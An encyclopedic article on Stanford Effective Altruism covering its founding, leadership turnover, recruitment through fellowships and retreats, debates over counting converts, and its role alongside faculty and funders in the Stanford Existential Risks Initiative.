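# Stanford Effective Altruism: its leaders, programs and turn toward AI

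## The group's founding and its leaders

Stanford Effective Altruism (Stanford EA) is a student group at Stanford University whose members try to work out how to do the most good, chiefly through their choice of career. It grew out of a meetup that started in the 2012–13 academic year. Its size has varied widely since then. A 13-person executive team ran it in 2020, and two organizers were looking for help at the start of 2026.

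Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of time and money. Many worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. This concern often goes with longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. AI alignment is work on making AI systems act as people intend.

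Two outside organizations come up throughout the group's history. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) funds, trains and advises local EA groups. It also runs conferences and the EA Forum, a discussion website where much of the written record on Stanford EA appeared. In its review of 2020, CEA counted about 250 active groups in 42 countries (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2020). It was paying organizers in 20 groups through its Community Building Grants, which let people make organizing their job. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is the largest funder of EA-related work. Its focus areas range from global health and farm animal welfare to biosecurity and risks from advanced AI, and it has spent more than $4 billion since 2014, according to Stanford EA.

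### A meetup with two names

A meeting notice from September 2014 puts the group's founding in 2012–13, most likely in the autumn of 2012. In it, Stanford THINK (2014) invited people to a Sunday discussion in Old Union, a campus building, and mentioned that this was the group's third year. THINK, short for The High Impact Network, was an outside network of EA groups. A second notice, Stanford EA's *Meetup* (2014), has the same date, building and topic, a checklist of rationality habits. The group was therefore using two names that autumn, probably because of its long struggle for recognition by the university.

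*Stanford EA History and Lessons Learned*, by early member Alex Richard (2015), is the fullest account of the group's beginnings and its struggle for official approval, which took over two years. Richard put part of the blame on the members themselves. At their first meeting they may have hinted that other student groups were doing less good than they could (he admitted that his memory was hazy), and university staff were reluctant to approve them after that. Staff rejected the group at first partly because of its tie to THINK, and eventually approved it as Stanford EA, not Stanford THINK. When a reader asked in the comments why Stanford objected to outside affiliations, Kelsey Piper, another early member, answered that she thought the university feared outside organizations would use the Stanford name for publicity or fundraising.

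In the first year, meetings were irregular and never drew more than four people. Richard thought many local groups fail at this point, when a founder gives up after perhaps four weekly meetings with one or two other people. To get past it, he thought, the founders and first members have to be friends outside the meetings, or become friends, because friendship keeps them coming while recruitment looks hopeless. By July 2015 Stanford EA was meeting twice a week, with a regular turnout of 20 to 25. He expected the next trouble to come when the original members graduated, which had not happened yet.

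### Who founded it

Reference works credit Kelsey Piper with founding the group, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. In May 2021, the EA Forum's *Kelsey Piper* entry described her as a former president of the group and did not mention her founding it. A later version, which counts her articles up to August 2022, calls her the group's founder and omits the presidency. The earlier documents don't settle the matter, since neither 2014 notice names a founder. Richard, who comes closest to a first-hand witness, wrote about founders in general terms and thanked Piper only for feedback on his draft.

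It is therefore safer to say that Piper was the group's president than that she founded it. She may well have been one of the few people who came in the first year, and in a group of four there is little difference between a founder and an early member. But the public record doesn't support naming her, or anyone else, as the sole founder.

Richard thanked Piper, Caroline Ellison and Michael Dickens for reading and commenting on his history of the group, which suggests that they knew it well. Ellison later ran the trading firm Alameda Research and pleaded guilty to fraud after the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Dickens posted Richard's account to the EA Forum. Neither Ellison nor Dickens is documented as holding office in the group, and Richard gave no title for himself.

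Claire Zabel's article in the campus newspaper, *A different take on giving back*, shows one way people were pitching these ideas at Stanford at the time. Zabel (2015) argued that Stanford students, with high-earning careers ahead of them, had a special opportunity to direct their earnings strategically and a duty to consider doing so.

### What Piper and Dickens went on to write

Piper led the writing team at Triplebyte, a company that screened applicants for technical jobs. In September 2018 she joined Vox to write for Future Perfect, a new section on effective altruist themes. According to the later EA Forum entry, she had published over 300 articles by August 2022, on subjects including cultured meat, deworming, electoral reform and the Doomsday Clock.

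She explained the thinking behind this kind of work in *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, a 2019 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization that grew out of the EA movement. News outlets compete with one another, and a quick piece on a topical political fight can draw a great many clicks for a few hours' work. Newsrooms therefore favor such pieces and give little space to subjects such as animal welfare or existential risk, however much they matter. Future Perfect was an attempt to give them that space. It had money from the Rockefeller Foundation and very little editorial direction, so its writers could choose subjects for their importance. This shows that such journalism can exist with a patron, but not whether a newsroom that depends on clicks could afford it.

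Dickens has continued to write for an EA readership. In late 2025 he published two posts on the EA Forum, "Alignment Bootstrapping Is Dangerous" and, on 20 December, "Wartime ethics is weird". Alignment bootstrapping is the plan of having AI systems do much of the work of aligning their more powerful successors. The obvious difficulty is that people who turn to AI because they haven't solved the problem themselves are poorly placed to judge whether its solution is sound. Defenders would reply that checking research is often easier than producing it.

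### One organizer, or a small team

Richard's prediction about graduation came true. Very little public material survives from the years between his post and 2019, and most of it comes from Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who later rebuilt the group. In *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, Jeyapragasan (2021) listed Stanford among once-successful groups that had "(almost) died". For a few years it had effectively one organizer, Jake McKinnon, who ran occasional talks and weekly discussions that few people attended. The group gained no new committed members in that time.

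Jeyapragasan arrived at Stanford in 2015 planning to become a doctor, but after his first year he began to doubt that medicine was the best way to help people. A Google search for something like "most impactful careers" led him to 80,000 Hours, and from there to a few Stanford EA meetings. Like others, he stopped going, and he stayed away for about three years. In 80k After Hours' *Kuhan Jeyapragasan on effective altruism university groups* (2022), an interview with Rob Wiblin, he explained that the discussions were clever and moved fast, that he didn't yet know what a randomized controlled trial was, and that nothing in them helped him decide what to do with his own life. The meetings were also on Sunday afternoons, and he had homework due on Mondays. Wiblin, who had visited the group several times, remembered it as very intelligent and "not the median university group".

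In 2019 McKinnon made finding successors his priority. He spent a lot of time talking to a few newcomers who were curious but not yet very involved, including Jeyapragasan, about how much good they could do by building up the group. The same year, CEA held a retreat for North American group organizers. Jeyapragasan got a place only because another Stanford member couldn't go. He heard about Community Building Grants there and decided that one would be a better use of his master's year than the teaching assistantship he had planned. CEA approved his application around April, and he began running the group in September.

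So the group's recovery owed a good deal to luck, but McKinnon's months of conversations had put someone in place to benefit from it.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) described the earlier period a little differently. In its 2020 review, it wrote that two years before, "dedicated leaders who had somewhat limited capacity" ran the group through a small executive team, and that one of the main activities was a discussion group on the book *Doing Good Better*. The two accounts can be reconciled, since a student group can have several officers while one person does nearly all the work, and Jeyapragasan did write "effectively". He was also barely attending in those years, so he probably learned about them from McKinnon. Both he and CEA had some reason to make the group's starting point look weak, since he was explaining a success and CEA was reporting on a grant. CEA still described more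 than one leader, which makes it a little more believable that the group had several officers.

Accounts of Jeyapragasan's working hours differ. He told 80,000 Hours that the grant was for 20 hours a week, but estimated in his own post that he spent around 40 while also completing his degree. CEA called the grant full-time. Part of the gap arises because his 40 hours included all the time he spent on EA, including reading, brainstorming and socializing, much of it in one-to-one conversations. He thought the most valuable part of the job, a good introductory course plus conversations with promising members, would have fit into 10 to 20 hours. This doesn't explain why CEA called the grant full-time. CEA may have enlarged the grant after the first year, or its staff may have been describing the hours he worked rather than the hours they paid for. Either way, an estimate of the work behind the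 group's growth should count about twice the hours in the original grant.

CEA's staff wrote that Jeyapragasan appeared to be directly responsible for many of the group's improvements. They also credited help from experienced people in the movement, several committed graduate students who had joined, and the launch at around the same time of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), a program of faculty and students. Jeyapragasan added the group's location in the San Francisco Bay Area and his luck in co-organizers. He said that he spent most of the first year finding five to ten dedicated organizers and getting SERI started, and that most of the visible growth came in the second.

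### From thirteen organizers to two

By the end of 2020 the executive team had 13 members, and separate programs covered AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. The public record is most detailed for this period, and fewer names soon appear in it. Jeyapragasan was still writing as the group's leader in 2021. His successor's name does not appear in the group's public accounts.

The next person who appears in a leading role is Gabriel Mukobi, who founded Stanford AI Alignment, a separate student group. In the *Against the Rules* podcast episode *Effective Altruism Still Has Friends*, recorded while he was preparing a book about FTX's founder, the writer Michael Lewis introduced Mukobi as a Stanford senior and a leader in an effective altruism organization. Lewis didn't name the organization or Mukobi's position, so the episode is weak evidence that Mukobi ever ran Stanford EA.

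The group later lapsed, though nobody has published when or why. Stanford EA appealed for help in an EA Forum post dated 5 January 2026. Its organizers had worked to revive the group in the fall, but their co-president was leaving for a research fellowship, and above all they needed another. The group had two organizers, about 12 interested members, working space, and what the post called great support from CEA.

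The Centre for Effective Altruism counted the revival as a success. In *Building sustainable momentum* (2026), its chief executive listed "reviving several groups at pilot universities (including Stanford EA)" among the results of 2025. That is fair if reviving a group means getting it to meet again, but a dozen interested people is fewer than the 20 to 25 who came regularly in 2015, and the group was advertising for a leader within months of restarting.

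Little had changed by August 2026. Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* page listed no leaders, only an announcement that the group was expanding its board "as members of previous leadership take leave for career opportunities". The list of distinguished alumni included two people, Jeyapragasan and Felipe Calero Forero, a 2023 computer science graduate who went on to research AI policy. The other entries were template text, each headed "Alumni Name". The website may just be unfinished, but an outsider can't find out from it who runs Stanford EA today.

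### Why succession keeps going wrong

In a conversation with Jeyapragasan for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin estimated that student groups lose a quarter to a third of their members to graduation each year. At the lower rate, an undergraduate group's membership turns over completely in four years. Organizers have even less time, because they must first find the group, come to care about it and agree to run it. That took Jeyapragasan about three years, and without a master's degree he would have had no time left to run the group.

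Richard estimates that only a fifth to a quarter of the people who come once go on to come consistently, so a group needs four or five first-time visitors to replace each regular it loses, and only some regulars will ever want to organize. Departures hurt small teams more. If a third of a 13-person team graduates, eight or nine people remain who know how to book the rooms and run the courses. If one of two organizers leaves, only one person still knows how, and that person has to do both jobs while recruiting a successor.

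Unlike a chess club, Stanford EA can also lose organizers because of its own purpose. It exists to move able students into work where they can do a lot of good, and its organizers are the students who take that aim most seriously. When one of them is offered a research fellowship, accepting it is often the right choice by the group's own principles. The two most recent departures on record, the co-president's and the board members', both fit this pattern.

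Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that an organizer may do more good by staying and changing two or three other people's careers than by starting their own early, because a career lasts about 80,000 hours and persuading someone to switch to a better one takes far fewer. The argument depends on those students not having switched anyway, which is hard to check. He had hesitated himself in his final year, when, he recalled, community building seemed a vague thing to plan a career around and only a few organizations offered full-time jobs in it.

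Organizers know the usual ways to plan for succession. Jeyapragasan passed on a rule from Yale's group that a student who is about to leave should not be the sole president, so that last year's president is still on campus to advise the new one. A grant can also help by freeing a student from other paid work. In 2020 the Centre for Effective Altruism was giving advice and funding for succession planning at MIT and Yale. But these remedies work only if at least two people are willing to serve as president and someone applies for the grant. Organizers at the University of Pennsylvania have also run short of such people. On 26 November 2025, about six weeks before the Stanford appeal, Hazem Hassan posted on the EA Forum asking for board members to help revive the group there.

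## How the group recruits and keeps members

Because the group loses organizers easily, it needs a steady supply of new ones. When Jeyapragasan took over in 2019, he centered recruitment on the intro fellowship, a course in which students discuss assigned readings each week in a small group. Such fellowships usually last six to ten weeks and have groups of three to ten people, according to the EA Forum's *Introductory fellowship* entry. Jeyapragasan based Stanford's first one on the syllabus of Harvard's EA group.

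### From a first course to the board

*Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* describes the route Jeyapragasan wanted new students to take. After the intro fellowship, they could take an in-depth fellowship, join a "sib-fam" that paired newcomers with experienced members, or start helping the organizers. Next came a career-planning course, reading groups and many one-to-one talks. The last step was joining the board, which ran all of this for the next set of students. Some people reached the board very quickly, and within a year of getting involved, board members had run a high-school summer program on critical thinking and EA and recruited professional mentors for in-depth fellowships.

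He considered the one-to-one talks very important. Nearly all the turning points in his own involvement had been readings or conversations. For instance, he had understood the idea of opportunity cost, but it only sank in when he heard other members apply it to their careers and to the executive team's limited time. He also told organizers to remind people of the next step several times, by email, in person and on social media just before a deadline. To win back people who had drifted away, he was setting up a database that would prompt quarterly calls to them.

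Most of the highly involved members had joined early in the fall quarter of their first or second year, Jeyapragasan wrote in *The importance of optimizing the first few weeks of uni* (2021). He thought the two months around the start of term mattered more for outreach than the rest of the year combined, because new students have free time then and haven't settled on their friends or clubs. One of his models was Stanford's a cappella groups, which he had joined as a student himself. They audition in the first week and persuade nearly 100 students a year to commit to six or more hours of singing a week before those students have had a chance to consider anything else. Another was the finance firms that recruit interns more than a year ahead. Both work partly by getting a commitment before people can compare their options, which makes them awkward models for a movement about choosing carefully.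 His answer was that EA groups had something much better to offer.

### Careers before donations

In 2015 Zabel had appealed to Stanford students as future high earners with money to give. Jeyapragasan found that they responded much better to talk about careers, and that mentioning career planning and mentorship drew the most fellowship sign-ups. He gave three reasons in *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*. Many students have little money, or feel that they don't have much. Asking for donations also leads to arguments about how rich people got their wealth and whether charity just patches up a system that needs reform, and careers don't provoke the same reservations. Above all, most students are already trying to work out what to do with their lives, and he thought universities gave them very little help.

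Ben Todd agreed in the comments and said this was part of why he had helped start 80,000 Hours. Organizers at the University of Pennsylvania tried to test the idea by recruiting under several names, including Penn Rationality and Penn Impactful Careers (Kwa, 2021, *Penn EA Residency Takeaways*). The results were inconclusive, and the organizers went back to a general pitch about solving the world's most pressing problems.

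Jeyapragasan preferred recurring programs to single events because McKinnon's talks and weekly discussions had won the group no committed members in earlier years. In March 2019 the group tried a full-day event, the *Workshop assessing policy and institutional interventions*, with 20 places. Once the group had the fellowship, it gained a couple of highly engaged members every quarter. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the old weekly discussions were recurring too. The fellowship added an expectation that the same people would come back each week having done the reading.

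Todd defended single talks, as long as organizers followed them up with one-to-one conversations or steered the audience into a course. In his experience, a talk lost most of its value if the marketing, logistics or follow-up went wrong. Jeyapragasan largely agreed, and gave an introductory talk every quarter to fill the fellowship.

### Smaller discussion groups

Stanford's first fellowship brought 15 to 20 people together for one weekly discussion, with catered food. Only one of them got more involved afterwards, and Jeyapragasan attributed this largely to a friendship with a member of the executive team. He then switched to groups of two to five fellows per organizer, and had the most success with three. According to *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, attendance rose, more people finished the readings, and fellows made friends with the organizers. After the change, 5 to 10 fellows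 a quarter said they wanted to get more involved, and 1 to 3 became highly engaged organizers.

Over the three quarters of an academic year, those rates would yield 15 to 30 interested fellows and 3 to 9 new organizers. At Wiblin's rate of turnover, a 13-person team needs three or four replacements a year, so even three new organizers would nearly maintain its size. Jeyapragasan also counted about ten people who had gone from knowing little about EA to being very serious about an EA-guided career, which is roughly in line with these figures.

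This can't all be credited to smaller groups. The comparison relies on a single earlier course that produced one recruit, and Jeyapragasan didn't report how many Stanford students took the later ones. At the old rate of one recruit for every 15 to 20 fellows, a course with 45 fellows would have produced two or three recruits with no change of format. The group also had more organizers by then, and they had more practice and were advertising hard. Groups of three need five to seven organizers for every 15 to 20 fellows, so each fellow also got more of an organizer's attention. Friendship explains the one recruit from the big discussion and may explain many of the later ones.

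A commenter with experience of Animal Advocacy Careers' online course pointed out a weakness of small groups. If one person drops out of a group of three, the other two may well lose heart.

Brown University's group had similar success with a similar mix of a grant-funded organizer, an intro fellowship, an in-depth fellowship and one-to-one career calls. The Centre for Effective Altruism reported that, by the organizer's own count, the group went from no highly engaged members to 37 within a year. This is some evidence that the combination works, but it can't show how much the size of the discussion groups matters.

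### Opening the courses to the world

When the pandemic began, the group moved its spring 2020 fellowship online and let anyone join. Jeyapragasan, who posts as kuhanj, described the results that December in *Stanford EA has Grown During the Pandemic; Your Group Can Too*. The change took little extra work, because several committed members were willing to lead discussions for another hour or two. EA groups at UCLA, Caltech, Rice and Erasmus ran the fellowship jointly with Stanford, and over a dozen organizers from other countries completed it. The group also ran a reading group on *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book about existential risk. More than half of its participants came from outside Stanford, and their participation kept the discussions going as attendance fell.

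By then Stanford EA had about twice as many weekly activities and active organizers as before the pandemic. Some of its experiments failed. Many members skipped the one-to-one conversations that organizers had matched them for, and few people came to the weekly discussions.

CEA's global online courses grew partly out of Stanford's intro fellowship. According to EA Virtual Programs (2021), Stanford opened the fellowship to people anywhere, Oxford did the same with its in-depth fellowship, and CEA helped with both before they became its regular service. That service had 959 participants in the first half of 2021. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that Stanford's course was "at least somewhat instrumental" in creating it. Stanford EA now says on its website, "We launched EA Virtual Programs", which leaves out Oxford and CEA.

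The published figures for Stanford's courses count different things:

| Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 195 | People in Stanford's intro fellowships in 2020, including members of other groups | Centre for Effective Altruism |
| About 300 | Participants in the intro fellowship in one term of the pandemic | 80,000 Hours |
| Over 500 | People who joined the first global rounds of CEA's virtual programs, which Stanford organizers ran | *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI* |

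If CEA's count for 2020 is right, the term with 300 people must have come later. It may be the July–August 2021 round that CEA ran with Stanford, which had 289 participants. The figures probably overlap, so adding them would count some people twice. They also don't include how many participants were Stanford students or how many finished.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) thought its grants had contributed to notable improvements at some groups but were not the only factor. It credited the Stanford group's growth to its grant, help from others, and two retreats it had held for organizers in 2019.

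### Meals, houses and retreats

Richard had thought that friendship kept the early group alive, and Jeyapragasan planned ways to encourage it. Members had a default dining hall and time for lunch every day, so anyone without other plans could turn up. He suggested inviting newer people to stop the core members from becoming a clique. A group chat that began with administrative messages slowly turned into a chat among friends.

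Some organizers also lived together during the pandemic, which Jeyapragasan found very motivating. In the comments on *Lessons from Running Stanford EA and SERI*, Todd, who had lived with colleagues himself, was uneasy about recommending it. He worried about romantic entanglements and about people losing their friends outside EA and any life apart from their work. Jeyapragasan replied that students often live with friends anyway and that the benefits usually outweighed the drawbacks. Todd then said that living with other EAs for a few years might suit a newcomer, but that he might encourage someone already heavily involved to live with people outside the movement. His advice is sensible and would apply to most of the people who were running the group.

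Jeyapragasan learned to run retreats from the Yale group's handover documents. By 2021 he was telling other organizers that a retreat took little planning, just booking a house, inviting the right people, and arranging food and travel. He also told them that several students he knew had changed their career plans after one. He didn't give dates or attendance for Stanford's own retreats, and the best-documented general retreat with a large Stanford group took place much later.

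The first West Coast EA Retreat was held at Bass Lake, California, from 10 to 12 April 2026. *We ran the first West Coast EA Retreat (a retrospective)* (AK, Alex and colleagues, 2026) reports 63 attendees, 50 of them students. Stanford sent 19, more than any other university. The group had reported about a dozen interested members in January, so either it had grown or the retreat reached people who weren't regulars. The weekend cost about $15,000, or roughly $240 per person, and CEA contributed $13,000.

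Introductory and advanced talks ran at the same time. Guests held two formal debates, on the usefulness of forecasting and on whether people who build EA groups should prioritize AI safety. The audience voted and wrote down which ideas they had found more persuasive. Attendees complained about seven hours of lectures with a single half-hour break, and about the three-hour drive from the Bay Area. AK and colleagues regretted admitting so many people who knew little about EA, since even one could spoil conversations for others, and suggested interviewing applicants in future. This surprised a commenter who had been to many retreats outside the United States and thought their main value was in attracting new people. The organizers answered that intro fellowships and one-to-one talks did that better. In 2021, however, Jeyapragasan had recommended retreats for incoming first-year students.

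### Helping other campuses

Stanford's academic year starts about three weeks later than most American universities'. In September 2021, several Stanford EA organizers used the gap to help EA groups elsewhere with their start-of-year recruiting, which they called a residency. At Penn, where the group had gone dormant, a Stanford student worked with Thomas Kwa, a student at Caltech. They put in about 300 hours over three weeks. They spent much of that time "tabling", or advertising the group from a table in a busy part of campus, and collected about 900 email addresses. They also held about 20 one-to-one talks and ended with a regional retreat for around 30 people. By November, Penn had six organizers and about 30 people in its intro course. Kwa estimated that the residency had put the group about four months ahead.

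A commenter from Philadelphia later reported seeing no evidence that the Penn group existed in 2022, and Kwa confirmed that there was basically no group left. Three of its potential organizers had dropped out of Penn. Kwa thought they were probably doing more good elsewhere, but he admitted that he and his colleagues had stopped thinking about Penn once they went home.

Ashley Lin, one of Penn's new organizers, wrote in an EA Forum comment that most of Stanford's other East Coast residencies seemed to have achieved less than Penn's. Princeton, for example, got one full-time organizer for a couple of days, while Penn got two for three weeks. Penn also had Lin, who already knew the Stanford student and could spare about 20 hours a week during a gap year.

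Meanwhile, Stanford was also running out of organizers. Kwa wrote that its board had nine people in early 2021, but that for a while late that year only one or two were running the group. Nearly everyone else, he said, had graduated, dropped out or given their spare time to other EA projects. He warned that some of this was rumor. If his account is roughly right, better recruitment could hardly have solved the problem, because the board lost seven or eight people in a year while the fellowship produced three to nine.

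### Counting converts

Jeyapragasan judged the group largely by how many members became highly engaged and planned their careers around doing good. Hawking (2022) objected to measures like this in *Bad omens in current community building*, a post about student groups in general. Hawking argued that organizers who think success means more "highly engaged EAs" by the end of the year will start persuading people when they should be exploring ideas with them. One organizer had admitted that if some series of moves would turn a new undergraduate into an AI safety researcher, they would "kind of want to" play those moves. Hawking saw this as a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

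To show how counting converts could go wrong, Hawking imagined two students at their first fellowship session. Alice has met plenty of clever people with strange ideas, and she disputes some of the assumptions. The facilitators thank her but don't really answer, and they keep relying on the same assumptions. Bob feels aimless and would like someone to tell him what to do, and the arguments impress him deeply. An organizer who is counting converts will spend the next few weeks with Bob. If this happens on enough campuses, the movement ends up short of people who find flaws in arguments. The organizers may never notice, because people like Alice rarely come back to explain why they left.

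Hawking called this model speculative, and the evidence for it comes mostly from the experience of Hawking and a few friends, one of whom had been treated much like Alice in a real fellowship. *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, by another student, describes something closer to Bob's experience. Almost everyone the student spoke to at a retreat ranked AI safety first, and the student went home convinced, then took several months to "sober up". Neither case is about Stanford, but Stanford did have some of the habits Hawking disliked. Hawking found scripted pitches off-putting, and Jeyapragasan shared a script for his introductory talk so that other groups could draw on it. Hawking also disliked organizers keeping records of their conversations with students without asking, and Jeyapragasan's planned database could have drawn the same complaint. His figure of 1 to 3 new organizers a quarter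 doesn't measure how many students like Alice the fellowship turned away.

Yet the hard, open-ended argument that Hawking wanted more of can also deter people. The older Stanford group had plenty of it, and it had put off Jeyapragasan himself.

When Wiblin interviewed him for 80,000 Hours and asked about the post, Jeyapragasan said that much of it rang true. He wanted members to think rigorously about how to do the most good and then do it. He wanted organizers to be honest about what they didn't know, rather than pick a cause and say whatever would get people to work on it. But most organizers were full-time students with little time to study every counterargument. He also thought that, sadly, the truth of an argument was only part of what changed people's minds, so he saw nothing wrong with trying to present ideas in a compelling way. Wiblin suggested inviting more outside speakers who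 knew enough to deal with objections properly.

Jeyapragasan also admitted a mistake of his own. Because the problems had seemed so important, he had tried to turn Stanford EA into a "factory of impact", with very big programs and as much outreach as possible. He mainly regretted that this had underserved the most engaged members, who he thought would probably account for most of the group's impact. This complaint differs from Hawking's, because an organizer could act on it by spending even more time with Bob, without helping Alice.

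### What the group offers now

Stanford EA currently lists two reading groups, each seven weeks long. Arete, the beginners' course, takes two hours of reading and an hour of discussion a week. It covers moral philosophy, how to choose among causes, and career planning. The Arete Fellowship began at Harvard in 2018 and spread to Duke, MIT and other universities, according to The Vanderbilt Hustler, a student newspaper. Gravitas has the same amount of reading, on emerging technologies and other global challenges, and its members meet for a weekly dinner. The group also advertises a project incubator as "coming soon".

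Stanford EA now holds four-hour career-planning sessions every Tuesday and Thursday evening, according to the page for its *Career Accelerator*. Members work for an hour at a time, with 20-minute breaks to socialize. They choose their own work, but the organizers promise to "pressure" them to make progress on career plans, internship applications and skills. The page gives the example of Avi, who came in unsure whether to work on AI safety or space governance. Over one quarter he read more than 50 papers, mentored three student research projects and won a six-month fellowship. His experience was probably not typical, since a reference to "the rest of our leadership" suggests that he was helping to run the group.

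The current list leaves out several steps of the 2021 route, including the in-depth fellowship and the sib-fams. Organizers now get more outside help. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Updates on CEA’s Pilot University Program* (2024) lists Stanford as one of ten universities whose organizers get a mentor from July, well before classes begin. Food is still part of the appeal. *College EA Meetups Everywhere Times*, a list of campus gatherings, advertises free pizza and boba at Stanford's.

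Students who leave Stanford EA can explain why through an anonymous feedback form on its *Get Involved* page. The group's manifesto calls effective altruism "a question, not an ideology". But the description of Gravitas opens by asserting that we live in a pivotal moment in human history, and a student who doubts this can debate it only if the dinner's leader is willing.

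## Work with Stanford faculty on existential risk

The best-known project Stanford EA claims as its own grew partly out of a course that two professors had planned without the group's involvement. In the summer of 2017, Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist at Stanford's medical school, wrote to Paul Edwards, a historian of technology Stanford had just hired, to ask whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. They had never met, and Edwards was still living in Michigan. Edwards says he accepted within half an hour.

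### The extinction course

Both men had long been thinking about the subject. Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, beside an air command base that he thought especially vulnerable to Soviet missiles, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). Edwards had worked on climate change for 30 years and, before that, on the role of computers in nuclear war.

They first taught "Preventing Human Extinction", listed as THINK 65, in spring 2019. The course covers four threats: climate change and environmental degradation, nuclear war, engineered pandemics, and AI systems that don't act as people intend. It also covers the psychological and social barriers that keep societies from recognizing them. Each student researches one threat in depth, first describing the danger and then looking for ways to reduce it. In 2020, one student chose nuclear war between India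 and Pakistan, and another chose misaligned AI.

About 100 students took the course in its second year, as COVID-19 was spreading. Luby and Edwards added more material on pandemics but didn't treat COVID-19 as an extinction risk. Even the disasters short of extinction that Luby had in mind would leave humanity largely illiterate, without its science or art and with no hope of recovery, as he explained in The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020).

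The course was part of Thinking Matters, a set of courses from which first-year students had to pick one. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that he believed it had the highest enrollment of the set for two years. That is good evidence that students preferred it to the alternatives, though fewer might have enrolled without the requirement.

### From a course to an initiative

The interest surprised Luby. After the first year, he recalled, "someone at Effective Altruism, maybe Kuhan" got in touch, and so did Open Philanthropy. They began to discuss how students who took global catastrophic risks seriously could build the skills to work on them. (These are risks that could destroy human civilization, whether or not they cause extinction.) Luby didn't date these conversations, but they must have started before December 2019, when Open Philanthropy made its first grant for the professors' work. Jeyapragasan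 had been running the student group since September.

The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) launched on 15 May 2020 with plans for a speaker series and paid summer research for undergraduates. It hoped to tie these to a new concentration, "Catastrophic Risks and Solutions", in the Science, Technology and Society major, which Edwards directed. The concentration had also come out of the course, but it was broader, and a student could use it to study a large Bay Area earthquake.

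Sources give two founding dates for SERI because the money came before the public launch. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where SERI is based, gave the year as 2019 in a 2023 announcement, *Stanford Existential Risks Conference*. The charity adviser Founders Pledge gave it as 2020.

### Who founded SERI

Stanford EA now says in its manifesto, "We founded SERI". Elsewhere on its website, it names the founders as "Kuhan and Stanford EA members", and in its *Project Incubator* it uses the word "launched". None of these versions mentions Luby or Edwards.

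At the time, The Stanford Daily described SERI as an alliance of the Science, Technology and Society program, CISAC, Stanford Global Health and the local effective altruism community. It named Luby and Edwards as co-leaders and Jeyapragasan as a student collaborator. Two weeks later, another Daily reporter traced SERI to the course. By then SERI had around 20 undergraduates, some from the course and some from Stanford EA. Founders Pledge's 2021 donor recommendation, *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, also begins its account with the two professors.

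The newspaper also corrected its first article two days after publication. It added that Jeyapragasan had designed SERI with others and had not linked Luby and Edwards to Open Philanthropy's money, and it revised its account of how people at SERI saw the future. The original had evidently given Jeyapragasan too much credit. The correction about money matters most here, because he would have a much better claim to be the founder if he had brought the professors their funder.

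Open Philanthropy had little need for an introduction to Stanford. Claire Zabel, its investigator for both of the main grants, was presumably the same Claire Zabel who had urged Stanford students in the campus newspaper to give strategically.

Jeyapragasan helped design the summer program, SERI's first real activity, and students soon ran most of what SERI did. Without them, the professors would still have had a popular course and a grant for student research, and they might well have built something smaller. The students could fairly say they co-founded SERI. Jeyapragasan came close to saying so in 2021, when he listed SERI among his team's achievements but added that it wouldn't have been possible without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy.

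### Who paid for it

Open Philanthropy recommended the first grant, $250,000 to Stanford University, so that Luby and Edwards could add student research and a speaker series to their teaching on catastrophic risks. The summer program was to have 10 to 20 projects with stipends of $7,500 each, which would have used at most $150,000 of the grant.

The second grant was much larger, at $1.5 million over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation that funds much of what Open Philanthropy recommends, dates it to January 2021 in its record *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*. Open Philanthropy again supported research and speakers, and added student fellowships, career development and faculty support.

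Edwards did not have a tenured post at Stanford and relied on grants and gifts to fund his work there. Founders Pledge suggested that donors could cover part of his salary for $100,000 a year, and that a similar sum would pay for a postdoctoral researcher who could also teach one or two undergraduate courses. It recommended SERI as a high-impact place to give, while admitting that the results would be slow and hard to measure. Founders Pledge drew on Open Philanthropy's research and, as it disclosed, had received grants from Open Philanthropy, so its recommendation was not an independent second opinion.

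In May 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $210,000 for summer stipends, paid through a separate nonprofit, according to Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Good Ventures also records a later gift of $630,000 for general support. By June 2022 the Survival and Flourishing Fund had given SERI another $125,000 and Effective Altruism Funds had given it $60,000, according to the EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* entry. The six grants described so far total nearly $2.8 million. All of them came from funders in or close to the EA movement, so SERI benefited from EA even where the student group wasn't involved.

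### What the students ran

The first summer program ran remotely for ten weeks, from 22 June to 28 August 2020. Applicants had to write a project proposal and have a mentor. Jeyapragasan was struck by how detailed the proposals were. They dealt with nuclear policy, bioengineering and, most of all, climate change. The Stanford Daily reported that accepting all of them would have cost "millions of dollars". If that figure is literal and covers only stipends, there were more than 250 proposals for at most 20 places.

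SERI opened the program to applicants worldwide in 2021 and took about 70 people. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research center at Oxford, did not hold its own summer fellowship that year, and its staff helped run SERI's. Jeyapragasan estimated that SERI provided a large majority of the world's internships on existential risk and longtermism that summer, though he acknowledged that the lack of an Oxford fellowship was part of the reason. By then, fellows had studied topics including the nuclear hotline and how quickly AI might become vastly more capable. The $210,000 for stipends comes to only $3,000 each for 70 people, so SERI must have paid less than in 2020, left some people unpaid or found other money.

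Students also organized a free online conference on 17 and 18 April 2021. By Jeyapragasan's count, over 1,000 people from more than 50 countries attended. The speakers included Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States. Jeyapragasan told 80,000 Hours that the conference was a large part of the inspiration for the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative. Discussions at the conference also led to a series of talks on careers in US policy.

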